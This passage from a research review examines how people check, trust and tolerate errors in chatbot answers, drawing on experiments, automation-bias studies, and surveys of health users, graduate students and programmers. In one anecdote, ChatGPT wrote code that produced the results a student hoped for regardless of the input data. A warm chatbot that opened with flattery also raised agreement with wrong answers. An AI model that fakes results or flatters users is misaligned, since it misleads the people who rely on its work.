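In a more recent experiment with a language model, a display meant to help people judge an answer also discouraged them from checking it. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared displays of the model's uncertainty about the whole answer, about each token (a word or part of a word), and about the relations stated in the answer. Only the relations display reduced how often people opened links or searched the web. One participant who saw it said, "I found the AI tool to summarize all key information". People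 who saw the whole-answer display checked less when the model was right than when it was wrong, which is closer to what a designer would want. Those who saw the token display agreed with the model more but did not check less, so agreement alone does not show how much people checked.

### A search engine one click away

Chatbot users can usually check an answer with a web search. *The Decision to Verify* tested how much this helps. Its 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the most plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot's answer appeared next to each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. Participants could click a button to search Google or use other sources, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited. Each question was worth an extra £0.10.

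Most people checked either all of the chatbot's answers or none of them. Not counting other chatbots and AI summaries, 82 people visited web pages for all six questions and 63 visited none. Whether the chatbot was right had no detectable effect on whether they checked.

The researchers conclude that checking depends more on the person than on the answer. This is fairly reasonable, because all six questions were worth the same, each search took about the same effort, and wrong answers looked like right ones. Under the three-option rule, a person should therefore treat all six questions alike, while people who differ in how accurate they think the chatbot is, or how much they mind the effort, should settle on different policies. People were still more likely to look elsewhere when they thought a question was harder for the chatbot. A rise of one standard deviation in perceived difficulty went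 with 1.5 times the odds of visiting an ordinary web page.

However, people who visited a larger number of ordinary web pages to check answers were no more accurate. The researchers had chosen questions on which sources conflict and used the most common misleading answer from search results as the chatbot's wrong answer, so many searches would have confirmed the error. Web searches probably catch more errors on ordinary questions, but the experiment illustrates the problem that imperfect checks pose in the decision models.

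Consulting another AI source was associated with higher accuracy overall. The benefit was clear when the first chatbot was right, but consulting another source had no significant effect when it was wrong. This fits Catalini and colleagues' concern that a second AI may miss the same errors as the first.

People also decide when to check by whether an answer looks wrong. "If the answers seem strange to me, I follow my gut instinct," one participant told Ryser and colleagues. This takes little effort, but it misses errors that look right, like those in the puzzles. Oliveira and colleagues saw a similar problem in their three academic evaluators, who relied more on surface features such as fluency as the tasks became denser.

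### Friendly answers and a button for checking them

A chatbot's manner can make a false answer more believable. In *Chat but Verify* (2026), Liao and Sundar asked 477 people to try what they described as a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a list and received false information, such as the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The researchers varied how conversational the assistant was, then asked participants how credible they found it.

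The more conversational assistant seemed more credible. Liao and Sundar attribute this to the "negative machine heuristic", the assumption that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgement. A conversational style makes this assumption less likely to come to mind, so people have one less reason to doubt the assistant.

The experiment also tested prompts to check the chatbot's answers. Participants saw either no prompt, a small warning icon, a button they had to click to verify the answer before continuing, or a button they could click if they wished. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a Penn State article (McVerry, 2026), reports that trust fell only among people who clicked a button. The icon alone did not lower it. Nearly half of the participants verified the information when they had the option. The article does not give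 the size of the effects on trust.

People who clicked voluntarily may already have been more doubtful, so the check may not explain all of the difference between them and the others. The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone in that group had to click it. But every answer in the experiment was false, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. With a chatbot that is usually right, a check that only made people more suspicious would also lead them to reject correct answers.

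*The Decision to Verify* found that a chatbot's manner had a similar effect. Half of the participants used a warm chatbot, which began each answer with "Amazing question!" and used emojis. They had about twice the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer as participants who used a neutral chatbot. They were not clearly more or less likely to check answers, and their accuracy did not differ significantly. A friendly style doesn't indicate how often a chatbot is wrong, so if it leads people to accept more errors, the most likely reason is that they underestimate the risk.

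### Answering for the result

Psychologists were studying overreliance on automation in aircraft cockpits in the 1990s. They call following an automated aid instead of looking for information oneself *automation bias*. It produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not signal it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid even though other information contradicts it.

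*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses. Across 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that their gauges and other instruments were always right.

Students with the aid nonetheless followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. They also missed 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 among students without the aid. They estimated that the aid's instructions were right 82% of the time, but the actual figure was 94%, so overconfidence in the aid can't explain these errors.

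Relying on the aid was still worthwhile, because students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. Students with the aid could have done even better by checking gauges already on the screen, but each look took attention away from the flying task, which needed it constantly.

Accountability should make checking more worthwhile. In a later experiment with students, *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that automation bias fell when participants had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, but not when they were accountable for other parts of the task. This fits the three-option rule, since checking takes time and helps only with results that depend on being right. An employee who has to justify how quickly they work has, if anything, a reason to check less.

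The effect was less clear among professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues varied the accountability demands on pilots flying simulated scenarios and found no significant effect on performance. But pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance double-checked more and made fewer errors. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) report the same link among both students and pilots in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*. This is weaker evidence than random assignment would provide, because careful people may both feel more accountable and check more. The imposed demands may also have added little to the accountability pilots already feel, since they answer for their flying every day.

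Two small experiments suggest that accountability can change how people work with an imperfect aid. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources together with an AI agent. The half who expected to justify their strategy took longer to decide and shared more resources with the AI.

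Accountability can also make people rely more on an algorithm. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla argue in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* that people who have to justify a decision may try to anticipate what their audience wants, which can make the decision worse. If a manager expects an auditor to value an algorithm's advice, following it may be the easiest choice to defend, even when the manager's own judgement is better. In the terms of the three-option rule, the loss from an error then depends on the source of the answer. An employee whose boss insists on AI may lose less from an error made with it than from one made without it.

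Blaming an AI does not seem to protect people much from being held responsible. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) asked people to divide responsibility between an adviser and the person who followed the advice, with higher scores assigning more of it to the adviser. When someone followed selfish advice, the average score was 37.8 for a human adviser and 35.7 for an AI, so those who followed an AI were held very slightly more responsible. The advice concerned selfish and generous behaviour, so people may judge a factual mistake differently.

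There is still no direct evidence on how personal liability affects people's use of chatbots. Shaw and Nave paid people for correct answers but did not make them justify their answers to anyone, and they list personal accountability as an influence still to be studied. Having to explain an answer to an experimenter is also much milder than the sanctions courts have imposed on lawyers for citing invented cases.

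### Who accepts wrong answers

People's traits can affect how much they rely on a model through the error rate they accept, their estimate of the actual rate, or their ability to spot errors. The table gives the effect of scoring one standard deviation higher on each trait, as an odds ratio. If half of a group follows wrong answers, doubling the odds would raise the share to two thirds, and halving them would lower it to one third. The last column is an interpretation, because the experiments did not measure these three factors separately.

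| Trait | Effect on the odds | What it probably changes |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI | × 4.4 of following a wrong answer instead of correcting it (Shaw and Nave); × 2.0 of agreeing with one (*The Decision to Verify*) | Estimated error rate |
| Need for cognition | × 0.46 of following a wrong answer instead of correcting it (Shaw and Nave) | Accepted error rate, because checking feels less costly |
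| Fluid intelligence | × 0.37 of following a wrong answer instead of correcting it (Shaw and Nave) | Ability to spot errors |
| Chatbot literacy | × 1.5 of answering correctly when the chatbot is wrong (*The Decision to Verify*) | Ability to spot and correct errors |
| Self-rated familiarity with the topic | × 0.64 of answering correctly when the chatbot is wrong (*The Decision to Verify*) | Belief in one's own ability to spot errors |
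| Confidence in one's answer | × 1.5 of answering correctly when the chatbot is wrong (*The Decision to Verify*) | Unclear |

Trust has the most consistent effect. In *The Decision to Verify*, participants who scored one standard deviation higher on trust in chatbots had about one-fifteenth the odds of visiting an ordinary web page. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, the 170 of 485 participants who opened the chat at most once scored about a point lower on trust in AI than the others (3.45 against 4.44), although the two groups had almost identical fluid intelligence.

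Both experiments measured trust after the task. Participants who had just caught the chatbot in a mistake might have reported less trust, which would make trust seem to influence behaviour more than it does. Controlling for this would require asking participants about their trust beforehand, ideally along with a numerical estimate of the error rate.

*Need for cognition* is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. It comes closest to changing tolerance itself, because people who enjoy such thinking find checking less of a burden. *Fluid intelligence* is the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, which the researchers measured with a two-minute test. In the first experiment, people with higher fluid intelligence were much less likely to follow a wrong answer, but need for cognition had no clear effect on following. In the second, neither trait predicted who followed the chatbot's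 advice.

*The Decision to Verify* found that people who were more familiar with AI terms and concepts were more likely to end up with the right answer when the chatbot was wrong. It found no clear evidence that they checked more often or agreed less with wrong answers. This familiarity may therefore help people choose a better alternative once they doubt an answer, more than it makes them doubt.

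People who felt familiar with a topic did worse when the chatbot was wrong and had about 1.5 times the odds of agreeing with it. Feeling familiar with a topic is different from knowing the answer, so this does not necessarily contradict the interviews in which people recognised errors in subjects they were researching. For example, someone who has read a little about animal intelligence may find it plausible that elephants were the first non-primates to recognise themselves in a mirror, which was one of the planted errors (the correct answer was bottlenose dolphins). A test of actual subject knowledge might well give the opposite result.

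The finding about confidence is harder to interpret because participants rated their confidence after choosing an answer. Those who had found convincing evidence against the chatbot would naturally feel surer, so the finding does not show that self-confident people are better at resisting wrong advice.

How difficult people thought a question was for the chatbot had a stronger influence than any of these traits, apart from trust's effect on checking. When perceived difficulty rose by one standard deviation, the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer fell to about 0.15 of their previous level, and the odds of agreeing with a right answer fell to about 0.21. Doubting the chatbot on a question therefore made people much more likely to reject its answer, but only slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

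People's ability to spot false information can also change as they use AI. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 67 people spent a month judging whether news items were real or fake and discussing them with an AI. Their accuracy improved by an average of 21% while they had its help, but by the fourth week their accuracy on new items without help had fallen by 15.3%. If this holds in larger groups, regular users could accept more wrong answers over time even if their tolerance for error stays the same.

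## Surveys of who uses chatbots for information and health advice

People in experiments use the chatbot that researchers give them, but about half of US adults don't use chatbots at all. National surveys have asked nonusers why, and have asked users what they think of the answers they get, especially answers about their health.

### Why half of US adults don't use chatbots

In February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults whether they ever use a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, and 49% said yes (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). In August 2024, 33% said yes when asked whether they had ever used one. Someone who had tried ChatGPT once and given up would have said yes in 2024 but could truthfully say no in 2026, so the new wording may hide part of the growth.

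Pew gave the 2,502 non-users five possible reasons and asked how much each one applied to them.

| Reason for not using chatbots | Major reason | Minor reason | Not a reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not interested in using them | 60% | 23% | 16% |
| Concerned about how their personal information will be used | 54% | 24% | 20% |
| Don't trust them to give accurate information | 45% | 30% | 23% |
| Don't know how to use them | 29% | 26% | 44% |
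| Think others will judge them | 3% | 11% | 85% |

Of non-users, 45% (about 23% of all US adults) said distrust of the answers was a major reason they don't use chatbots. But it ranked third among the major reasons, and almost a quarter of non-users said it was not a reason at all. Non-users gave nearly two major reasons on average (the percentages add up to 191%). Someone who distrusts the answers may also have no use for them, in which case they wouldn't use a more accurate chatbot either. Others may be uninterested because they expect the answers to be unreliable. The survey therefore can't show how many non-users would start if errors became rarer. It also doesn't distinguish people who accept very few errors from people who think chatbots are wrong most of the time.

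People mention distrust less often when the question is about ChatGPT alone. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people from an online research platform, of whom 74 gave reasons for not having used ChatGPT in the past year. Of these, 34 saw no need for it, 11 didn't trust AI, and only three said it had given them unsatisfactory answers. The experiments in which people watch an AI make mistakes may therefore apply to few of these non-users.

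Some people who don't use chatbots still read answers written by AI. In Pew's February survey, 60% of adults said they read the AI summaries above search results. Only 49% use chatbots, so at least 11% of adults read the summaries without using a chatbot. The summaries take no effort to request, and some people may care more about that than about accuracy.

People's worries also don't reliably predict their behaviour. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 77% were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools. Yet 41% of those who had used AI for health had uploaded their own medical information, and most of them were concerned about privacy too. Someone who worries about inaccuracy might likewise use a chatbot if the benefit were large enough.

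### Convenient, but not highly accurate

Health is a useful test of error tolerance because a wrong answer can do serious harm. In October 2025, Pew asked 5,111 US adults where they get health information. Pasquini, Stocking and colleagues (2026) report in *Where Do Americans Get Health Information, and What Do They Trust?* that health care providers are the most common source and the one people consider most accurate. The figures in the table come from Pew Research Center's *Users of social media and AI chatbots for health information* (2026), which covers the same survey.

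| Source | Adults who use it at least sometimes | Users who call its information highly accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Health care providers | 85% | 65% |
| Major health websites | 60% | 48% |
| Social media | 36% | 7% |
| AI chatbots | 22% | 18% |

Among people who get health information from chatbots, 48% called it highly convenient but only 18% called it highly accurate. Another 23% called it not too accurate or not at all accurate, and nearly 60% were in between or unsure. More people get health information from social media than from chatbots, though far fewer of its users consider it highly accurate. The comparison is imperfect because people also come across health posts without looking for them, but it suggests that many people use sources they don't consider very reliable.

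In June 2026, Pew surveyed another 3,488 adults. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, such as working out what was causing symptoms or understanding lab results. The 22% from October counts only people who get health information from chatbots at least sometimes, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that use grew. Of the 34%, 47% found the information extremely or very helpful, 48% somewhat helpful and 5% less than that. An answer can be helpful without being fully reliable, for example if it suggests a question to ask a doctor.

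Few people seem to choose chatbots because they think the answers are especially good. In KFF's poll, 65% of those who had used AI for health said that wanting quick information or support was a major reason. Only 18% said a major reason was that the information was as reliable as what a provider would tell them, though another 47% called this a minor reason. Among Pew's non-users, 45% named distrust of the answers as a major reason for staying away. Doubts about accuracy thus seem to deter more people than confidence in accuracy attracts. One would expect this if people tolerate errors up to a limit, avoiding chatbots they think exceed it and otherwise caring more about speed and cost.

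### Why frequent users rate accuracy higher

In Pew's October survey, 45% of people who got health information from chatbots often or extremely often called it highly accurate, compared with 13% of those who got it sometimes or rarely.

Some people probably use chatbots more because they believe the answers, but use can also change beliefs. Regular users may learn which questions a chatbot handles well and stop asking the others. They may also grow confident because they rarely find out that an answer was wrong. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people who never learned the correct answers followed a language model about equally often whether it had been right or wrong.

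A third possibility is that something else, such as a liking for new technology, leads people both to use chatbots more and to judge them more generously. In Pew's June survey, 60% of adults who were more excited than concerned about AI used chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who were more concerned. The pattern also appears outside AI, since 24% of people who often use social media for health information called it highly accurate, compared with 3% of those who use it less often.

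If beliefs about accuracy drive use, many occasional users may be holding back because they think the error rate is too high, and better accuracy could persuade them to use chatbots more. If people instead form these beliefs through use, a high rating may only show that someone has used chatbots for a long time. Pew could help separate the two explanations by surveying the same members of its standing panel before and after they start using a chatbot.

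People can use chatbots often for health information without believing that the information is highly accurate. If 45% of frequent users, 13% of less frequent users and 18% of all users gave the top accuracy ratings, then roughly 16 in every 100 people who get health information from chatbots are frequent users. About 7 of these 16 call the information highly accurate and 9 don't. Of the 84 less frequent users, about 11 call it highly accurate.

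KFF found similar gaps. In its poll from early 2026, 69% of those who had used AI for physical health advice trusted AI tools at least a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who hadn't. In May, KFF (2026) asked 2,480 adults whether they could tell true health information from false when it came from an AI chatbot. Of those who used AI for health at least monthly, 69% were confident that they could, compared with 51% of the others. KFF did not test whether they could, so the frequent users may be better at spotting errors, or they may use chatbots because they overrate their ability to do so.

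### When a doctor costs too much or takes too long

Someone with a health question can often ask a doctor instead of a chatbot, and a doctor is often also the best person to check the chatbot's answer. If they have to book an appointment just to check the answer, asking the chatbot first doesn't save them a visit, so they must choose between using the answer unchecked and going to the doctor. Someone who can't afford a doctor can't get an answer or a check from one, so they have reason to accept more errors from the chatbot, as the three-option rule predicts.

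Wrong answers matter less for people who are going to see a doctor anyway, because the doctor can correct the mistake with little extra effort. Many people use chatbots alongside doctor visits. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports a Gallup survey of more than 5,500 US adults in late 2025. Among those who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 59% had used it to do their own research before seeing a doctor and 56% had done so afterwards. Almost half of those who had used AI for health said it made them more confident in talking with a provider.

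Others use AI because they can't get care. In the Gallup survey, 14% of recent users turned to AI because they couldn't pay for a visit, 16% because they couldn't access a provider, and 21% because a provider had dismissed or ignored them. Inability to pay was a reason for 32% of users in households earning less than $24,000 a year, but for only 2% in those earning $180,000 or more.

KFF found that 19% of people who had used AI for health said a major reason they did so was the cost of seeing a provider. Among those with incomes below $40,000, the share was 32%. Among users under 30, 38% said a major reason was that they didn't have a regular provider or couldn't get an appointment, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over.

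The share of people who mention cost depends heavily on what the survey asks. West Health, which ran the survey with Gallup, reports that 27% of recent users did not want to pay for a visit, about twice the share who were unable to pay. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), which lists the detailed results of the June survey, shows that 43% of all chatbot users, or about two thirds of those who use chatbots for health, go to them for health information at little or no cost. Many of them could presumably afford a doctor but don't think their health question is worth the price.

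Insurance status gives a more direct indication of how people use chatbots when medical care is expensive. Pew's October survey found that uninsured Americans were modestly more likely to get health information from chatbots, after accounting for age, income and other factors. Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information* cites KFF figures showing that 40% of uninsured adults had used AI for physical or mental health information, compared with 31% of insured adults. KFF's breakdown shows a gap for mental health (30% of uninsured adults against 14% of insured adults) but not for physical health.

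This fits the idea that people accept more errors when they have no good alternative, but doesn't prove it. Uninsured people might consider chatbots more accurate than insured people do, or ask about different things. A stronger test would compare insured and uninsured people who think chatbots are wrong equally often. It's also not certain that uninsured people would accept more errors, because a wrong answer can harm them more. If it delays a diagnosis, they may have to pay for more expensive treatment themselves.

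In the United Kingdom, the National Health Service (NHS) provides most care free of charge, so the drawback of seeing a doctor instead of using a chatbot is more often the wait than the price. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) reports a survey of 2,093 UK adults in March 2026, in which 15% said they had used a chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a family doctor or another NHS service. Those who had used chatbots for health could choose up to three reasons. A quarter said they had been waiting too long for NHS services, and 11% cited the cost of private care. The most common reasons were convenience (46%), curiosity (45%) and being unsure whether the problem was serious enough for a doctor (39%). Only 14% said they had expected the advice to be good enough.

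People's choice between an AI and an alternative also depends on how likely the alternative seems to make mistakes. King's College London asked whether people would trust a doctor or an AI more to predict which patients were most at risk of a stroke. The share choosing the doctor fell from 58% to 45% when the question described the doctor as being at the end of a long and busy shift, even though the AI was no more accurate.

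### Skipped visits

The clearest sign of reliance in these surveys is skipping a doctor's visit. West Health-Gallup asked people whether AI advice was the reason they "did not go see a healthcare provider" they would otherwise have seen (*Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)*). Raynes and Maese report that 14% of recent users said yes.

They estimate that this amounts to 14 million adults, but they also say that 25% of adults have used AI for health, and 14% of that group would be only about 9 million people. Gallup asked 2,407 people the question, more than 40% of the sample, so it may have counted recent users more broadly than the 25% suggests.

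Many of those who skipped a visit were not fully convinced by the advice. Among recent users, 14% skipped a visit but only 4% strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information, so at least 10% skipped one with weaker trust or none. Some probably accepted a risk of error knowingly, while others may have trusted the information "somewhat" and thought that was enough. 11% of recent users also said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe, so at least some people notice what they take to be serious errors.

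Among Gallup's recent users, 33% trusted AI health information, 33% neither trusted nor distrusted it, and 34% distrusted it. KFF's poll put trust at 69%, but it counted "a fair amount" of trust as trust, while Gallup offered a neutral answer. The two surveys would roughly agree if most of Gallup's neutral group would have chosen "a fair amount".

In the UK survey, 21% of those who had used AI for health had at some point decided against seeking professional care because of a chatbot's response, while 76% said a chatbot's response had encouraged them to seek it. Some complaints are too minor to need a visit, so skipping one isn't necessarily a mistake. To find out how often skipping does harm, researchers would have to compare the chatbot's advice with a doctor's assessment of the same complaint.

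In KFF's survey, 58% of people who used AI for physical health had seen a doctor or other provider afterwards, and 42% of those who used it for mental health had seen a mental health professional. Young adults followed up less often. Among all adults under 30, 36% had used AI for physical health and 21% had done so without following up, which is more than half of the young users. This may partly reflect their difficulty in getting appointments, but young people also tend to have less serious health problems.

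### Checking and following the advice

In May 2024, Yun and Bickmore asked their 297 participants which online sources of health information they had used in the past year, and whether they had cross-checked the information or followed the advice.

| Source | Number of users | Cross-checked the information | Followed the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines | 291 | 49.5% | 63.2% |
| Health websites | 203 | 31.0% | 65.0% |
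| Social media | 119 | 36.4% | 50.0% |
| Health forums | 84 | 22.6% | 58.3% |
| Chatbots | 63 | 19.4% | 48.4% |

Chatbot users were the least likely of these groups to check the information and also the least likely to follow it. Yun and Bickmore describe this as greater caution. That fits the lower rate of following, but a cautious person who wanted to use the advice would probably check it more. Perhaps many people read a chatbot's answer out of curiosity and did nothing with it, so they had no reason to check it. A third of the chatbot users had asked about diet and a third about fitness, topics where a mistake often matters less than with medication.

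Thirty people followed a chatbot's advice and only 12 cross-checked any of it, so at least 18 followed it without checking. Those who checked mostly used web searches and reputable health websites. None mentioned asking a health professional, although this was the most common way people checked information from search engines.

With only 63 chatbot users, the figures are imprecise. Given sampling error alone, the true rate of cross-checking could be anywhere from about 11% to 31%, and the true rate of following a chatbot's advice anywhere from about 36% to 61%, so the data can't show that people follow chatbots less than social media or forums. Participants came from a platform for paid online surveys, so they were probably more comfortable with technology than most people. A year later, most people who answered Kelley and colleagues' question about checking said they checked AI output, but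 the question and the respondents were different, so this doesn't show that checking has become more common.

The median rating for both accuracy and trustworthiness was 4 out of 5 for every source, including chatbots. But people checked and followed the sources at different rates, so trust ratings alone would have been a poor guide to how much they relied on each one.

### Age, education and income

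Chatbot use varies most by age. In Pew's February survey, 66% of adults under 30 used chatbots, compared with 61% of those aged 30 to 49, 42% of those aged 50 to 64 and 23% of those 65 and over. In the UK survey, 92% of people aged 25 to 34 had used a chatbot at least once, compared with 46% of those 65 and over.

The age gap doesn't seem to come mainly from different views of accuracy. In Pew's October survey, similar shares of older and younger people who got health information from chatbots considered it accurate, but 47% of those under 50 found it easy to understand, compared with 31% of those aged 50 and over. This comparison may miss older people who never started using chatbots because they think they're inaccurate. Familiarity probably matters too. In February, 66% of adults under 30 had heard a lot about chatbots, compared with 20% of those aged 65 and over.

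Young adults use chatbots more than older adults do, even though they are the age group most pessimistic about AI's effect on society. Among adults under 30, 48% expected that effect to be negative over the next 20 years and 14% expected it to be positive. People who are excited about AI are still more likely to use chatbots for health, so enthusiasm probably explains differences between individuals better than differences between generations.

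In the US, 66% of upper-income adults use chatbots, compared with 49% of middle-income and 41% of lower-income adults. Results for health use are mixed. Kikuchi and colleagues found that upper-income adults and people with a four-year college degree were more likely to use chatbots for at least one health purpose. In KFF's May poll, about three in ten adults in every income and education group reported monthly use for health. Overall, 29% of adults reported monthly use, up from 17% in June 2024. Yun and Bickmore found no significant link between years of education and using chatbots for health.

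Lower-income people who use AI for health are more likely to do so because they can't afford a doctor, yet lower-income people don't use it more overall. One reason may be that fewer of them know the tools well. In Pew's February survey, 36% of lower-income adults had heard a lot about chatbots, compared with 59% of upper-income adults. KFF found that people with higher incomes or a college degree were also more confident that they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true.

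## Research and programming: continued use of tools that people distrust

Most Americans who get health information from chatbots don't consider it highly accurate, but they can often ignore an answer or ask a doctor. Many researchers and programmers have similar doubts about language models but use them at work every day. How much error they tolerate depends largely on how long an error takes to find. A computer can catch some mistakes in code within seconds, while a specialist may need days to find a mistake in a research paper.

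### How graduate students keep using a tool they distrust

For *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is* (2026), Viana, Erickson and colleagues interviewed 36 graduate student workers at a US research university between May and September 2025. All but one used language models. Thirty-two used them for writing, 32 for summaries and 27 for programming. Fifteen of the 36 were not native English speakers.

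Viana and colleagues describe continued use as a cycle. A user notices a failure, which reveals a *risk*, and does something to reduce that risk (*mitigation*). The user then finds a reason to accept the remaining risk (*justification*), and that reason lasts until the next failure.

One doctoral student at first asked ChatGPT for all their code in R, a programming language for statistics, and at one point forgot how to set up a data frame, R's basic kind of table. The student then spent two hours prompting ChatGPT for a difficult step without success, before learning to do it from documentation and videos in thirty minutes. Soon after, a graph stayed the same whatever data the student put in, because ChatGPT had added a function that generated the results the student hoped to see. The student had accepted the code without noticing this. The student now turns to documentation first but still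 uses ChatGPT for tasks that "don't have to be like a hundred percent accurate".

The table gives the number of participants who described some of the risks, mitigations and justifications.

| Step | What participants described | Number out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Hallucinations | 35 |
| Risk | Relying on the model too much | 28 |
| Risk | Advice that could do real damage | 20 |
| Mitigation | Setting limits on what to use it for | 35 |
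| Mitigation | Checking against a source other than a language model | 31 |
| Mitigation | Dropping it for tasks that take too much repair | 22 |
| Mitigation | Comparing answers from several models | 12 |
| Justification | Using it only for tedious or low-stakes tasks | 33 |
| Justification | Saving time | 29 |
| Justification | Demands of the university or the job market | 17 |
| Justification | Everyone else uses it | 15 |

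These counts don't show how often the problems occurred. The interviewer had a follow-up question about whether a tool had ever stated a "fact" that turned out to be completely false, and almost any regular user could recall an example.

Most participants routinely checked chatbots' answers. One described reading an answer and then going "somewhere else to verify it". Another opened several chatbots side by side and compared their answers.

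Twenty-two people had stopped using language models for some task because checking took too long, but still used them for others. One student stopped using them to find research papers because the models kept inventing papers, and sorting the real ones from the fake would take "as much time or more" than an ordinary search. Under the three-option rule, people should work by hand in such cases.

Some answers made people doubt whether they should have asked a language model at all. One participant's model told them to sterilise frogs with ethanol, which would have killed the frogs. Viana and colleagues distinguish such harmful advice from ordinary hallucinations because, once someone has acted on the advice, rephrasing the question can't undo the damage.

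The cycle starts only when a user notices a failure. If the student's graph had changed plausibly with the data, the invented function might have ended up in a thesis.

### Whether continued use shows satisfaction

Two standard theories treat use as a sign that people like a tool. According to the Technology Acceptance Model, people adopt a technology if they find it useful and easy to use. According to the Expectation–Confirmation Model, they keep using it if it met their expectations and satisfied them. Viana and colleagues argue that neither theory can explain why people keep using a tool they believe is harming their writing and their skills. They describe these people as complying with outside pressure and sustaining their use of the tool through checking and other work that nobody else sees.

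Several participants described pressure to use language models. One said of the job market, "If you're not doing it, somebody else is." Another normally refused to use the tools for brainstorming but made an exception once when stressed and out of time. Nine of the 15 non-native speakers said the tools helped them meet a standard of English that their colleagues met without effort.

The interviews are good evidence that people can use a tool without being satisfied with it, since one participant was ashamed of using a chatbot for writing but did so anyway. They are weaker evidence that pressure is the main reason people keep using these tools. More people mentioned saving time (29) than institutional demands (17) or their peers' use (15), and the student who spoke about competition also said that the tool could save "hours a day". The Technology Acceptance Model allows for people who find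 a tool useful but dislike depending on it.

In the three-option rule, pressure makes working without the tool less attractive. Suppose a text takes an hour to write by hand and a chatbot's version takes 30 minutes to check. Using the chatbot and checking its work is worthwhile if fewer than half of the texts need to be redone by hand. If people who never use the chatbot also fall behind their colleagues, and this is as bad for them as losing 15 minutes per text, checked use is worthwhile as long as fewer than 75% need redoing. A student in a competitive department may therefore put up with more errors than one in a relaxed department, even if both find the errors equally annoying.

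Viana and colleagues also suggest that people may value a tool more after putting so much effort into correcting it. Interviews can't test this, because people may not be aware of the effect.

The participants were volunteers from a single university, so people with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to take part. Participants may also have exaggerated their caution to the interviewer. In academic work, a text is also evidence of its author's ability, so secrecy and shame about using AI are more likely than in a firm that only wants a working product. The sample included only one non-user, so the interviews can't show how people who keep using AI differ from those who stop. Comparing departments that expect different amounts of AI use would be a better test of how much pressure matters.

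### What programmers say they trust

Surveys of programmers reach far more people, and the best-known is run every year by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Its *A look back before we look forward* (2026) puts the share of developers who use AI tools at 44% in 2023, 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025. Ardan Labs' *What the 2026 Developer Survey Reveals About AI Adoption and Trust* (2026) gives 83% for 2026. That figure is hard to compare with the earlier ones because Stack Overflow reworded the question that year, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains. Respondents also choose to take part, mostly after seeing the survey on Stack Overflow's own site, blog or email list, so programmers who now ask a chatbot instead of visiting the site may be less likely to see it.

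In Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), 14,304 people said how much they trusted the output of AI tools at work.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
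| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow reports that more than 87% of respondents have some trust in AI output, compared with 31% a year earlier, but this is weak evidence that programmers' opinions changed, because the survey also changed its answer options. The 2026 figure adds up the four answers that contain the words "I trust it". In 2025, according to the trade magazine ADTmag (2026), respondents rated their trust in the accuracy of AI tools, and 46% distrusted it while 33% trusted it. Someone who accepts only what they can easily verify counts as trusting in 2026 but might well have chosen "distrust" in 2025.

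The 2026 answers are more informative about tolerance for error. The most common answer is that using the output and checking it depends on how much effort the checking takes. In two other answers, trust depends on the stakes. Only one respondent in 15 trusts the output for important decisions.

Programmers' choice of tasks fits these answers. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know well, where they can judge the result quickly. Only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot production systems, the live software that customers depend on. Yet 73% of people who use coding assistants or agents use them daily, which suggests that programmers use these tools often while trusting them with only some tasks.

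The time it takes to check AI output doesn't explain every refusal to use it. Ardan Labs reports that 46% of respondents don't use AI for communication and don't plan to, although a short email takes little time to read over. They may agree with a graduate student who felt that a message to an adviser should be in one's "own voices".

### Errors that tests catch and errors that they miss

ADTmag reports that 66% of developers in the 2025 survey complained about AI answers that were almost right, and 45.2% said that debugging AI-written code took more time. Code that is completely wrong is often less trouble, because it fails as soon as someone runs it.

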